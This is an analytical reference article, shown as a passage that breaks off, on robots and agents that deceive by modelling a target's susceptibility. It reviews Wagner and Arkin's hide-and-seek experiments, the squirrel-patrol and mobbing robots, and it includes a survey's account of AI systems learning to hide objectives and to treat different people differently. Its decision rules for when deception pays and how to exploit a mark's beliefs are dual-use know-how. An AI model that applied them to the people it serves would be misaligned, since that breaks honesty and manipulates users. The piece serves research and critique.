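# Deception by robots and agents that model other agents' susceptibility to false beliefs

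## What it means to model a target's susceptibility

Robots and software agents can deceive much as people and animals do, by sending a false signal and gaining when someone else acts on it. Some first estimate whether a particular target will notice the signal, believe it and act on it, and use that estimate to decide what to send, or whether to send anything. Work on such agents comes from robotics, machine learning, computer security and military planning, and it borrows its basic ideas from biology, game theory and philosophy.

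*Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011), arguably the first detailed study of robot deception, describes a valuable robot on a military base that is being overrun. The robot has to hide from the attackers in one of three corridors. It can hide in the left corridor and leave muddy tracks leading to the centre one, but whether this works depends on the attacker. A soldier who looks at the floor may follow the tracks. A machine that searches only by infrared won't see them, so the robot would do better to leave a source of heat in the wrong corridor. A soldier who has met such robots before may see the tracks and search a different corridor.

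The robot here is the deceiver, the pursuer is the mark (the con artist's word for a victim), and the tracks are a false signal. The mark's susceptibility is how likely it is to perceive the signal, believe it and act on it. To estimate that, the robot needs a partner model, a stored description of what the mark can sense and do, and what it wants and believes. Wagner and Arkin's central claim is that knowledge of the mark is critical to how well a deception works. But plenty of deceptions work on nearly everybody, and muddy tracks may be one of them, so it is unclear how much the model adds.

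### Two definitions of deception

Wagner and Arkin define deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator", a definition they take from Bond and Robinson's *The evolution of deception* (1988). They chose it because it does not require a mind, and they wanted to cover unconscious and unintentional deception as well as planned deception.

Biologists need a definition of deception that doesn't require intention. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, lure the males and eat them, but it would be odd to say that a firefly intends a male to believe something. As Artiga and Paternotte explain in *Deception* (2017), biologists use benefit in place of the intention that philosophers require for human deception. A signal is deceptive if it misinforms the receiver, the sender gains and the receiver loses. Requiring a benefit separates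 deception from simple error. When a bird mistakes a stick for a snake, the stick hasn't deceived it, because the stick gains nothing.

Artiga and Paternotte set out the philosopher Brian Skyrms's definition of "misinforms". A signal misinforms if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. The information that a signal *m* carries about a state of the world *q* is log₂(P(*q*|*m*)/P(*q*)), which measures how far the signal moves the probability of that state. Suppose the probabilities are one pursuer's beliefs, and the muddy tracks raise the probability that the robot is in the centre corridor from 1/3 to 0.8 and lower the probability for each of the other two from 1/3 to 0.1. The tracks then carry about +1.26 bits about the centre, where the robot is not, and about −1.74 bits about the left, where it is. The tracks don't change the infrared machine's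 probabilities, so for that machine they carry zero bits.

The intentional definition of deception depends on what the deceiver intends and believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional version, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Current work on language models often keeps the requirement of intention. In *AVCORP*, a collection of 5,000 annotated utterances from the bluffing game Avalon, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require that the deceiver intentionally lead its target to form or keep a belief the deceiver thinks is false, in order to advance the deceiver's own goal.

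The two definitions differ on camouflage. A grasshopper coloured like moss falsely communicates that there is only moss and rock on the branch, and it benefits by staying alive, so it is a deceiver under Bond and Robinson's definition. It is not one under the intentional definition, because it has no view about what birds think. A camouflaged soldier does have the intention, but it is unclear whether the enemy has acquired a false belief ("nobody is there") or merely failed to acquire a true one. Some philosophers count the second as "negative" deception. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reply that keeping someone ignorant is not deceiving them.

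Whether a machine can count as a deceiver depends on how deception is defined. *AI Deception*, a survey by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), defines it by three conditions on a signal, none of which is intention. The receiver's resulting action must actually or potentially benefit the sender, the action must be a rational response to what the receiver now believes, and that belief must conflict with the sender's own. These conditions are easier to check than an intention, but applying the third still requires saying what the system believes.

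The functional reading is still the workable one for robots and software, but it must allow for the beneficiary usually being the operator. An army benefits when its robot stays hidden, even though the robot itself has no stake in the outcome. Artiga and Paternotte would go further and drop the benefit from the definition, because deceivers usually gain but don't have to. One of Wagner and Arkin's own suggestions supports them. A rescue robot might have to deceive a panicking victim to win cooperation, in which case the victim is the one who benefits.

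### False beliefs and orders of reasoning

Representing somebody else's false belief takes a special ability, unlike merely having one. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child is then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. To answer "in the basket", the child has to keep track of a belief they know to be wrong. Psychologists call the wider ability theory of mind. *ToM4AI 2026*, the proceedings of a workshop on building it into machines (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), describes it as attributing beliefs, intentions, desires and emotions to oneself and others.

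Some partner models don't involve theory of mind. A robot that knows its pursuer has an infrared sensor and no camera can rule out muddy tracks as a false trail using only that fact about the pursuer's equipment. The robot needs theory of mind when it has to predict what the pursuer will conclude from the tracks, which depends on how deeply the pursuer itself reasons.

An agent of order 0 models no minds. An order-0 pursuer treats tracks like any other physical trace and searches the centre corridor. An order-1 robot models an order-0 agent, so it expects this and lays the mud as a false trail. An order-2 pursuer expects robots to lay mud, so it searches somewhere else. An order-3 robot expects that search, so it walks to the centre corridor, leaving real tracks, and stays there. Philosophers discuss a verbal version of the order-3 robot's strategy. Pavel tells the distrustful Trofim, truthfully,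 that he is going to Pinsk, so that Trofim will conclude he is going to Minsk. This easily fits the intentional definition of deception, but it is hard to call "false communication" because Pavel's statement is true.

Wagner and Arkin note that such reasoning can go on forever, with each side knowing that the other knows that the tracks are fake. A deceiver should reason just one order above its target, which is where Saad and colleagues place it. If it reasons at a higher order, the deception can fail, as when the order-3 robot's real tracks lead an order-0 pursuer straight to its hiding place. The deceiver therefore needs to know something about its target to choose the right order. Against people, only a few orders are probably useful, since behavioural models that Saad and colleagues cite suggest that humans mostly reason at the first or second order.

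### Three probabilities and a decision rule

Wagner and Arkin unfold Bond and Robinson's definition into five steps. The deceiver selects a false signal and transmits it; the mark receives it, interprets it, and lets the interpretation influence what it does. The last three steps happen on the mark's side, and a deception can fail at any of them. Susceptibility, *s*, is therefore a product:

*s* = P(perceives) × P(believes, having perceived) × P(acts as the deceiver wants, having believed)

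Because the terms multiply, *s* is zero if any one of them is zero. Even if the infrared machine is the most gullible pursuer on the base, its *s* for muddy tracks is zero.

A high *s* does not by itself make deception worthwhile. *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018) stresses that deception takes resources and effort, that no plan can guarantee the behaviour the deceiver wants, and that the mark may investigate and collect evidence. Cost and risk change the deceiver's incentive. A simple rule puts these considerations together. It is ordinary expected-value arithmetic, a piece of bookkeeping for this reference and not a result from the literature:

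deceive when *sB* > *c* + *dL*

Here *B* is the gain if the deception works, *c* the resources used to send the signal, *d* the chance of getting caught and *L* the loss if that happens. If *B* = 10, *c* = 1, *d* = 0.2 and *L* = 15, the right-hand side is 1 + 3 = 4. We can now compare two targets who differ only in how readily they believe what they see.

| | Perceives | Believes | Acts | *s* | *sB* | *c* + *dL* | Net |
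|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting mark | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.504 | 5.04 | 4 | +1.04 |
| Wary mark | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.216 | 2.16 | 4 | −1.84 |

Only the trusting mark is worth deceiving. The break-even point is *s* = 0.4, which with these numbers corresponds to a mark who believes the signal about 56 percent of the time.

The same arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much a partner model adds. Suppose nine in ten marks are trusting. A deceiver that sends the false signal to everyone nets 0.752 per mark, while one that can identify the wary marks and leave them alone nets 0.936. The model adds 0.184 per mark, so the deceiver should not build it if doing so would reduce its payoff by more than that. Now suppose only half are trusting. Deceiving everyone loses 0.40 per mark, so a deceiver without a model should do nothing, but one with a model still nets 0.52. The model adds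 most when marks differ and the deceiver would otherwise be close to indifferent between deceiving everyone and deceiving no one. When all marks are equally gullible, the model doesn't help the deceiver decide whether to deceive, though it may still help it choose between mud and heat.

The rule gives both marks the same *d*, though a wary mark is surely more likely to catch the deceiver, since 56 percent of wary marks notice the signal and disbelieve it, compared with 24 percent of trusting ones. *B* must also be the gain over sending no signal, because a pursuer who picks blindly among three corridors would go wrong two times in three even without the mud.

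When the target is a person, the three probabilities may depend on factors that deceptions exploit. Masters, Kuhn and Luff (2025) identified such factors in *Towards a framework for detecting deceptive contextual and behavioural signals*, drawing on the work of professional deceivers in defence, cybersecurity and stage magic. A workshop then examined 21 such factors. *Inside Deception*, an extended abstract by Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues in the 2026 proceedings, reports the results. Five of the factors seemed mainly to conceal the truth, six to create false belief, and ten to trigger reflexive action, which is action taken without much thought.

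The participants tried to formalise two of them. One was repetition, especially through several channels. In experiments, people rate a claim as truer after hearing it again, with the largest increase at the second hearing and smaller ones after that. The participants proposed that repeats from a single source should raise belief logarithmically, and that each additional source should multiply it. The other was urgency, which they measured with an existing formula for time pressure. It subtracts the time available from the time a task requires, divides the result by the time required, and then scales it to fit people's ratings. If a buyer needs ten minutes to decide and is given four, the time pressure is 0.6 before scaling. The time available is whatever the buyer believes it to be, so a false deadline can also create urgency.

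These groups fit the product only roughly. Concealment lowers the chance that the mark sees the truth, which is not quite the same as raising the chance that it sees the false signal. The ten triggers of reflexive action fit less well, because the product assumes that belief comes before action, and a hurried buyer may pay without coming to believe anything in particular. For deceptions of that kind, *s* will be too low. The count of ten also does not show that haste matters more than belief, since the abstract gives no measure of how strong each factor is.

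### Where the model comes from

A deceiver can get its partner model in four ways, and they differ in what the model costs and how it goes wrong.

The simplest way for a deceiver to learn about its target is to be told. In Wagner and Arkin's hide-and-seek experiments, the pursuer honestly answered questions about its own sensors. Few enemies would do this. More realistically, an operator describes the target, and the deception is only as good as the operator's information.

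A deceiver can also use data about many earlier targets to estimate probabilities like those in the table. These are group averages, so they help with a particular target only if the deceiver can tell which group that target belongs to. They also become outdated when targets learn.

A deceiver can also infer its model from the particular target's behavior. A pursuer that ignores fresh false tracks probably cannot see them or does not trust them, and a second false signal, such as a sound, might show which. This takes time and repeated contact, which a robot with only one chance to hide does not have. It also makes the deceiver easier to deceive, because a target that knows it is being watched can change its behavior to mislead the observer.

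The last way is through training rewards, which can produce a deceiver even when no designer wants one. Chen and colleagues trace deceptive tendencies in AI systems to imitation of deceptive training data, to rewards that fail to capture what the designers wanted, and to goals that generalise badly beyond training. They argue that in many training regimes a system gets more reward by hiding its objectives or capabilities. If the reward also depends on whom the system is dealing with, training can favour different behaviour towards different people. This can happen without anyone writing a description of the target, so there may be no file to inspect for one.

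Masters, Kuhn and Luff hold that every deception exploits the deceiver's model of its target. Wagner and Arkin make a similar point about camouflage, which works only on targets with the right kind of eyes, so the deceiver's knowledge of the target can be tacit. But if tacit knowledge is enough, any successful deception proves that the deceiver had a model, and the claim that models matter becomes very hard to test. A better test of whether a system models its target is whether its behaviour changes when the target changes. A grasshopper shows the same green to a bird and to an infrared camera, while a robot that lays mud to deceive a soldier and heat to deceive a machine is adapting its deception to the target. An experimenter can run the same comparison on a trained system by changing only the person it is dealing with.

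## The Georgia Tech robots that played hide-and-seek

Wagner and Arkin made this kind of comparison in simulation at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research. They changed the pursuer's sensors and counted how often a hiding robot got away. The experiment was part of a 2009–2011 project on how a robot can decide whether a situation calls for deception and which false signal to send.

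### When to deceive

Wagner and Arkin were interested in robots that deceive occasionally. Covert operations might call for a robot that deceives constantly, and many other jobs for one that never does, but a robot that deceives occasionally needs a way to decide when. Wagner and Arkin based their method on interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology which holds that people adjust their behaviour to the pattern of rewards and drawbacks they see in a situation.

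The robot first builds an outcome matrix, the payoff table used in game theory. Each cell pairs an action by one side with an action by the other and gives the value of that pair to each side. The robot fills in the cells from a model of itself and from its partner model, which at this stage lists the actions open to the other side and how much the other side values each result. It then computes dependence and correspondence from the matrix. Dependence runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the other side's actions affect a side's payoff. Correspondence runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the two sides' interests agree. The situation warrants deception if dependence is above 0.49 and correspondence is below −0.33.

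Wagner and Arkin derive both requirements from Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. They argue that if the two sides' interests agreed, a true signal would serve both, so a false one implies conflict. They also argue that a deceiver can benefit only if its payoff depends on what the mark does. They treat the two requirements as necessary but not sufficient, because the robot must also have a false signal that it can produce.

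Wagner and Arkin (2008), in *Analyzing social situations for human–robot interaction*, give the formulas, which come from the psychologists Kelley and Thibaut. Each player has three quantities. "Own" is the average difference that the player's own choice makes to its payoff, and "other" is the average difference that the other player's choice makes. "Joint" is the player's average payoff when the two choices match, minus its average payoff when they differ. Then:

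dependence = (other² + joint²) / (own² + other² + joint²)

correspondence = 2(own₁ × other₂ + own₂ × other₁ + joint₁ × joint₂) / (the sum of all six squares)

In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players get 8 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 12 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 4 on average, so "own" is −4. The other player's cooperation raises it by 8, and "joint" is 0. Dependence is therefore 64/80 = 0.8 and correspondence is 2(−32 − 32)/160 = −0.8, so the situation passes the test.

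Wagner and Arkin applied the test to five standard situations and compared the verdicts with ordinary human behaviour.

| Situation | Both cooperate | One defects (defector, cooperator) | Both defect | Dependence | Correspondence | Printed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 12 each | 6, 6 | 0 each | 0.5 | 1.0 | No |
| Competitive | 6 each | 12, 0 | 6 each | 0.5 | −1.0 | Yes |
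| Trust | 12 each | 8, 0 | 4 each | 1.0 | 0.2 | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 8 each | 12, 0 | 4 each | 0.8 | −0.8 | Yes |
| Chicken | 8 each | 12, 4 | 0 each | 1.0 | 0.2 | Yes/No |

The results for the Cooperative and Competitive situations look right, since teammates rarely deceive each other and poker players often do. Lending a friend money is an example of Trust, and negotiating a house contract is an example of Chicken. Wagner and Arkin count the match with everyday experience as preliminary support, and say that confirming it would take psychological experiments.

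Trust and Chicken have the same coordinates but different verdicts. The formulas do give 1.0 and 0.2 for both, so the coordinates are not a misprint. Trust rewards players for making the same choice and Chicken rewards them for making different ones, so "joint" is 4 in one game and −4 in the other. But the formulas use only the square of that number and the product of the two players' numbers, which are both 16 in either game. Since 0.2 is not below −0.33, both situations fail the test, and Chicken should have a plain "No".

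Wagner and Arkin explain the double verdict by saying that Chicken warrants deception if the risky action has a significantly higher payoff than the safe one. This is true of some versions of the game. With payoffs of 16, 8, 1 and 0 instead of 12, 8, 4 and 0, the formulas give 0.93 and −0.37, so Chicken warrants deception. If only the top payoff changed, it would have to rise from 12 to about 135 to give the same verdict.

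Dependence is at least 0.5 in all five situations, so the threshold of 0.49 excludes none of them and only correspondence separates them. In an earlier manuscript, Wagner and Arkin set the dependence threshold at 0.66, which the Competitive situation would have failed, although they printed "Yes" beside it. At 0.49 it passes by 0.01. They call the thresholds application-specific, which is reasonable, but it means that the agreement with human intuition depends partly on where they set them.

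Wagner and Arkin also tried the test on 1,000 two-by-two matrices of random payoffs, and 191 of them warranted deception. In the control condition, two simulated agents each picked the action that was best for itself. In a second condition, the deceiver gave the mark a false version of each matrix that passed the test, and the mark always acted on it. In a third, the mark acted on the false version only 80 percent of the time. The deceiver's average payoff was significantly higher in both deceptive conditions than in the control, and the whole difference came from the 191 matrices that warranted deception.

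They concede that this may look trivial, but answer that nobody knew how large the benefit would be or how fast it would shrink when deceptions failed. However, the experiment only compares deceiving sometimes with never deceiving. To show that choosing when to deceive helps, they would have needed to test an agent that deceives every time. That agent would probably have done at least as well as the one that deceives sometimes, because false signals carry no penalty in this simulation and nobody gets caught.

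The 19.1 percent figure is also not an estimate of how often real situations warrant deception, because it depends on the thresholds and on how the payoffs were drawn. If payoffs follow a normal distribution, the formulas imply about 21 percent of matrices pass with the dependence threshold at 0.49 and about 17 percent at 0.66. Wagner and Arkin give 19.1 percent in both versions of their article, so they probably did not rerun the simulation when they changed the threshold.

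A later experiment raises doubt about whether deception requires a conflict of interests. In *Lies and Deception*, Wagner had a small humanoid robot look at a playing card and tell a person whether they had guessed its colour. In the cooperative version, the robot and the person each scored 10 points if the person came away believing the guess was right, and each lost 10 otherwise. The robot lied every time the guess was wrong. Those lies were false statements that benefited the robot, so they count as deception under Bond and Robinson's definition. But the two players' interests agreed completely, so the test would have ruled deception out. Wagner resolves this by reserving "deceptive" for lies that leave the hearer worse off, which is close to the biologists' requirement that the receiver loses.

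The test also leaves out the mark's susceptibility, *s*. It bears on *B*, the gain if the deception works, but leaves out the decision rule's other terms for the cost of the signal and the risk of getting caught. A robot with no chance of fooling its enemy would pass just as easily. The two-corridor hide-and-seek game always passes, because it has a dependence of 1 and a correspondence of −1, the most extreme values possible. The robots in the experiments that follow could therefore always assume that they should deceive, and only had to work out how.

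### How to deceive

Wagner and Arkin give the deceiving robot two payoff matrices. The true matrix holds the real payoffs, given where the robot intends to hide, and the mark doesn't know them. The induced matrix holds the payoffs the robot wants the mark to believe are real.

Suppose the robot is going to hide in the left of two corridors. In the true matrix, searching left is worth +10 to the mark because it finds the robot, and searching right is worth −10 because it misses. The algorithm picks the mark's action that would be worst for the robot, which is searching left, and subtracts a constant from its value. It adds another constant to the value of every other action. If both constants are 20, searching left appears to be worth −10 and searching right +10, which are the payoffs the mark would face if the robot were on the right.

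Wagner and Arkin used 10 for the constants in their earlier manuscript, which would have brought both of these payoffs to zero and given the mark no reason to prefer either corridor. Very large constants are also a problem because they describe a belief that none of the robot's false signals could produce.

The robot then searches its list of false signals for one that would produce the induced matrix. For each signal, it predicts how the mark's beliefs would change, works out the matrix the mark would then have in mind, and measures how close that is to the induced matrix. Wagner and Arkin first measured closeness by the ordinary distance between the two sets of numbers, but this counted differences that had no effect on where the mark would search. They instead averaged the value of each of the mark's actions over all possible hiding places and compared the averages.

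Predicting how the mark's beliefs will change is the hard part, and Wagner and Arkin suspect it is also the hardest part of deception between people. They used a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The robot's location is the cause, and a heat signature, a sound and a set of tracks are its effects. Both the robot and the mark know this, so the robot can expect the mark to infer its location from the evidence.

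In their worked example, the heat, the sound and the tracks all point to the right-hand corridor. The network gives a probability of 0.931 that the robot is there and 0.0345 for each of the other two corridors. The robot multiplies the mark's payoffs by these probabilities, so finding the robot on the right is now worth 9.3 to the mark, and finding it in either of the others is worth 0.3.

The ratio of the two probabilities is 27 to 1, as we would expect if each kind of evidence is three times as likely to turn up in the robot's own corridor as in any given other corridor (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). On that assumption, a single signal would raise the mark's belief from 1/3 to only 0.6, and two that agree would raise it to 0.82.

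The network has no variable for suspicion, so extra evidence always makes the mark more certain. In the terms used earlier, the robot is an order-1 deceiver that models its mark as order-0, and a seeker that suspects a trick would require a different model. The robot is also given its list of false signals, and Wagner and Arkin leave open how it could learn to invent a new one.

### Three questions about sensors

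Wagner and Arkin wanted to know whether a deceiver does better when it knows more about its target. They simulated a game of hide-and-seek with three corridors. The hider picked a corridor at random and left a false signal of tracks, heat or sound. The seeker then chose one corridor to search. There were eight types of seeker, one for each combination of infrared, hearing and vision, from no sensors to all three.

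Before hiding, the hider could ask the seeker up to three questions about whether it had infrared, auditory and vision sensors. The seeker always answered honestly. The hider escaped 78 percent of the time when it asked no questions and 95 percent of the time when it asked all three. It escaped about 66 percent of the time against a seeker with no sensors, the rate expected from a random search of three corridors.

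The following calculation of what these rates should have been was made for this reference and does not come from Wagner and Arkin. It assumes that the eight types of seeker are equally common, that the hider lays one false signal, that a seeker that perceives the signal always follows it to the wrong corridor, and that any other seeker searches at random. If *p* is the chance that the seeker perceives the signal, the hider escapes with probability *p* + (1 − *p*) × 2/3.

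| Questions asked | Chance that the seeker perceives the signal | Expected escape rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 83.3% |
| 1 | 3/4 | 91.7% |
| 2 | 7/8 | 95.8% |
| 3 | 7/8 | 95.8% |

With no questions, the hider picks a signal blindly, and half of all seekers have the matching sensor. With one question, the answer is yes for half the seekers, and the hider uses the signal they can perceive. For the other half, the hider tries one of the two remaining signals, which half of those seekers can perceive. The chance that a seeker perceives the signal is therefore 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. A second question raises it to 7/8 in the same way.

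The third question adds nothing. If either of the first two answers was yes, the hider already has a signal that will work. If both were no, only one signal is left that could work, and the hider should use it whatever the third answer is. For example, if a seeker has no infrared and no hearing, the hider lays tracks. If it then learns that the seeker can't see either, it has nothing better to try. Wagner and Arkin expected more knowledge to mean better deception, but knowledge helps only when it could change what the deceiver does, as the first two answers could.

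The expected rate of 95.8 percent for three questions is close to the reported 95 percent. The expected 83.3 percent for no questions is slightly above the reported 78 percent and just outside its margin of five points, so some seekers may not have followed signals they perceived. By the same calculation, the escape rate averaged over the four conditions is about 92 percent against seekers with one sensor and 97 percent against seekers with two. Wagner and Arkin found no significant difference between those groups.

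They report thirty runs for each condition, which is hard to reconcile with their results. No whole number of escapes out of thirty comes to 78 percent, since 23 is 77 percent and 24 is 80. Margins of error as narrow as theirs, five points at 78 percent and three at 95, would require more than 200 runs. Thirty runs against each of the eight types of seeker, or 240 per condition, would fit both the percentages and the margins.

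By calculation, a hider that left no evidence would escape 66.7 percent of the time. Laying a blindly chosen false signal raises this to 83.3 percent, and using the partner model to choose a signal that suits the seeker raises it to 95.8 percent. Deceiving at all therefore adds 16.7 points, and tailoring the deception adds another 12.5. In the reported results, tailoring adds more than deceiving at all does, 17 points against about 11.

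But this hider could lay only one false signal. If it could lay tracks, heat and sound together in the same wrong corridor, it would fool every seeker that had any sensor. Under the same assumptions, it would escape 95.8 percent of the time without knowing anything about the seeker. Using the partner model would then let the hider lay two fewer signals, but it would not escape more often. The model would matter more if signals took much effort to lay, or if a signal that fooled one seeker made another suspicious, but neither was true in the simulation.

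A seeker with no sensors found the hider about a third of the time, more often than any other seeker. Quiet Babylon's *Your Lying Cheating Robot Heart* points out that the seeker's weakness becomes an advantage here, and compares the deception to bluffing at poker, which works only on a player good enough to read the signals. The commentary also notes that a false trail reveals the robot's presence to the enemy. The seeker in hide-and-seek already knows there is a robot to find, but soldiers overrunning a base might not.

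#### What the questions do and don't test

The hider in this experiment didn't have to estimate the seeker's susceptibility, because the seeker disclosed it when questioned. Wagner and Arkin used the questions as a simple way to pass knowledge from one robot to the other. They suggest that in a realistic setting the hider might see for itself that the seeker had a camera or a microphone, but building that kind of vision was far beyond the scope of their work. The shortcut is reasonable, but it means the 95 percent result is for a deceiver that always receives correct information without having to work it out.

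Each meeting was also a one-off, so neither robot could learn from earlier rounds. Wagner and Arkin say that without this restriction, the experiment would have degenerated into a competition between learning algorithms. But it also meant that no seeker learned that tracks can be false. A seeker that had been fooled a few times could have started ignoring every signal, and would then have found the hider a third of the time.

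They also chose not to compare their algorithm with a control algorithm. Deception can succeed because the deceiver is good or because the mark is weak, and they argue that in a new field without established measures, beating a control might only show that the control was weak. Without the comparison, we can't say how good the algorithm is. This weakens the claim about knowledge less, because the hider that asked no questions serves as a control for that claim.

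Wagner and Arkin claim that the results link theory of mind to success in deception, which overstates what the experiment showed. The hider's questions were about the seeker's equipment. The experiment varied only one of the three probabilities that make up susceptibility, the chance that the mark perceives the signal. Every seeker that perceived a signal was assumed to believe it and act on it, and the hider used the same network to predict the beliefs of all the seekers. A hider could get the full benefit of the questions by looking up the answers in a table that matches sensors to signals.

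Wagner later designed a game in which the robot does have to learn who is likely to catch it lying. It uses the guessing game with the cards, except that the person can now challenge what the robot says, and a robot caught lying loses 20 points. People in orange prisoner's uniforms challenge 80 percent of the time and people in green doctor's uniforms 20 percent of the time. The robot starts without knowing these rates. It learns how often each person challenges, groups similar people together, and uses the colour of a newcomer's clothes to predict their group. The design also includes two control robots. One assumes everyone challenges half the time, and the other learns about each person but carries nothing over to the next. This is much closer to inferring susceptibility from behaviour, although the challenges followed a preset schedule and did not depend on anyone's actual suspicions.

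### The physical trials

For the trials with real robots, Wagner and Arkin used two Rovios, small wheeled robots with a webcam on an extendable neck. Blue, red and green markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and a robot driving past usually knocked some of them over, leaving evidence of where it had gone. To leave a false trail, the hider drove as if towards one hiding place, knocked over the markers for that route, and then changed course.

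The hider and the seeker separately learned which markers went with which route by driving to each hiding place ten times and recording what fell. Nobody told the hider what the seeker had learned, so its partner model simply assumed that the seeker would read the markers as it did. But the hider had knocked over the red marker on all ten of its drives to the centre, while the seeker had done so on only five.

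In Wagner and Arkin's example, only the red marker has fallen, and the hider gives the centre a probability of 0.94. This figure follows from the seeker's counts, while the hider's own counts give 0.85. The mix-up doesn't affect the deception, because both robots would pick the centre.

The hider escaped in 15 of 20 trials. All five failures happened because it knocked over the wrong markers. In two of them it tried to signal the centre and missed the red marker, and in the other three it accidentally hit a marker that gave its position away. It also left the wrong signal in two other trials but escaped by luck. The deception worked in all 13 trials in which it left the right signal.

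The 75 percent therefore mostly measures how well a Rovio can steer. It is also not far above the 67 percent expected if the seeker searched at random, in which case the hider would have about a 30 percent chance of escaping at least 15 times in 20. The 13 out of 13 is better evidence that the seeker followed the false trail, because random searching would produce that result only about 0.5 percent of the time.

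Comparison with random searching understates the benefit of deception, however, because this seeker could read the markers, and a hider that drove straight to its hiding place would have left a real trail. If we combine the hider's counts with the seeker's and treat the markers as independent, as the network does, the seeker would have found a hider that did not deceive it about 87 percent of the time. By this estimate, the false trail raised the hider's chance of escape from about 13 percent to 75 percent.

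By the same counts, the hider had an easier way to win. With all three markers standing, the seeker's best guess is the right-hand hiding place, so a hider that could reach the left or the centre without touching anything would have escaped every time. The hider in the trials couldn't take advantage of this because it picked its hiding place at random before it evaluated signals.

The physical trials don't test whether knowledge of the mark helps, because there was only one seeker and it always had the same camera. The evidence that it does comes from the simulation, which most of the press coverage left out. Georgia Tech's press release, *Researchers Give Robots the Capability for Deceptive Behavior*, gives the 75 percent figure but not the simulation or the rate expected from chance. It opens with a robot deceiving an enemy soldier and calls this the scenario of an experiment. The soldier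 comes from an example Wagner and Arkin used to motivate the work, and the mark in every trial was another robot.

News reports repeated the release and sometimes exaggerated it. CBS News' *Researchers Report Teaching Robots to Lie* described software that lets robots deceive "humans or other intelligent machines", though neither experiment involved deceiving a person. Live Science's *Sneaky Robots Taught the Art of Deception* described robots that base their ploys on a victim's capabilities and desires, then moved directly to the 20 trials with the markers, as if the trials had tested this. Time's *The Deceitful Robot* (2010) suggested that the ability to deceive brings the robot closer to successful interactions with humans. Discover's *A hide and seek playing robot learns how to lie* was more accurate in calling the seeker "naive". Wagner and Arkin made a more modest claim in the article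 itself, calling the trials a preliminary indication. They also asked for public discussion of whether anyone should build such robots.

Robots had also deceived each other before, without anything like a partner model. Live Science's *Robots Learn to Lie* describes an experiment in which robots looking for food at first flashed their lights at random. As they crowded round the food, the lights revealed its location. Over successive generations the more successful robots became more secretive, and by the 50th generation they were much less likely to shine their lights near the food than elsewhere.

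## Robots that mislead by how they move

The hide-and-seek robots deceived by leaving false evidence behind them. A robot can also mislead an observer by where it goes and how long it stays there. The partner model then describes how the mark interprets the robot's motion. Most researchers in this area have given the robot one fixed model of the mark, and in several experiments they knew the model was correct because they had programmed the mark themselves.

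### A robot squirrel and a bluffing bird

Tree squirrels hide food in several places and patrol them. Biologists have observed that when a possible thief is nearby, a squirrel visits empty sites instead. Shim and Arkin, in *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot* (2012), programmed a simulated robot to do the same.

When the robot sees no competitor, it patrols its real caches. It chooses its next cache with probability proportional to the food stored there, and stays for one second per item. If three caches hold 10, 1 and 1 items, a robot at either of the small caches goes next to the large one ten times in eleven. When it sees a competitor, it patrols empty sites instead, choosing among them with equal probability and pausing at each. It returns to the real caches once the competitor is out of sight.

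The competitor wanders until it sees the squirrel robot, then times how long that robot stays in one place. If the stay exceeds a set threshold, the competitor goes there to look for food. If it finds none, it resumes wandering. Its rules don't make it remember the empty site or become more suspicious.

Shim and Arkin ran the simulation 30 times with deception and 30 times without, and measured how long the competitor took to start stealing. The competitor took 7.69 minutes on average without deception and 10.4 minutes with it, 35 percent longer (p = 0.0009).

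The results of the physical trials were weaker. In *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior* (2014), Shim and Arkin gave a real competitor robot between one and ten minutes to find the food, with five runs at each time limit. Deception made a difference only at the three- and four-minute limits. The competitor succeeded in all five runs against the honest robot at both limits, but against the deceptive robot it succeeded in two of five runs with three minutes and three of five with four. With five minutes or more, it always succeeded. A short delay might still be useful. In IEEE Spectrum's report on the work, Arkin suggests that robots guarding ammunition could patrol this way to gain time until reinforcements arrive.

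It is unclear how much of the delay came from the false signal. The honest robot kept stopping at its caches in full view of a thief, while the deceptive robot avoided its caches when the thief was in sight and also drew it to empty sites. Shim and Arkin didn't test a robot that kept moving while the thief was in sight, which would have hidden its caches without signalling anything false.

The squirrel robot detects whether a competitor is present but treats all competitors alike. In the physical trials the competitor's threshold was three seconds, so a robot that knew this could have kept checking its real caches in plain sight, leaving each one after two seconds, and the competitor would never have raided them.

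Arkin's group also studied robots that might pretend to be stronger than they are. They based this work on the Arabian babbler, a desert bird that joins others in harassing a predator until it leaves, which biologists call mobbing. A weak bird that joins the mob is bluffing, because the predator could probably catch it. Davis (2012), in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and its role in Bioinspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, simulated mobbing with a biological model in which some bluffing can survive among mostly honest signals.

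The value of a bluff depended on the size of the mob. Suppose a hawk gives up when six birds harass it. If a weak bird joins five strong ones, the hawk leaves and no bird is hurt. If it joins only three, the hawk attacks anyway and the weak bird is in danger. Arkin's *Robots that Need to Mislead* (2012) reports that, in the simulations, bluffing was the best strategy when it brought the mob up to the minimum size that made the predator flee. In smaller mobs, complete honesty gave the lowest death rate unless the penalty for bluffing was reduced.

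The only thing a bluffer needs to know about the predator, therefore, is how large a mob it will tolerate. The simulated birds faced one fixed kind of predator, so they never had to judge whether a particular hawk was bolder than most. Arkin says that deceiving a target for longer would require far more sophisticated models of that target.

### Inferring a goal from a path

The squirrel robot's competitor looked only at how long the robot stopped. People also draw conclusions from a robot's path. If a robot arm swings to the left, we assume it is reaching for something on the left. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) expressed this inference as a formula that a robot can use to plan a misleading path.

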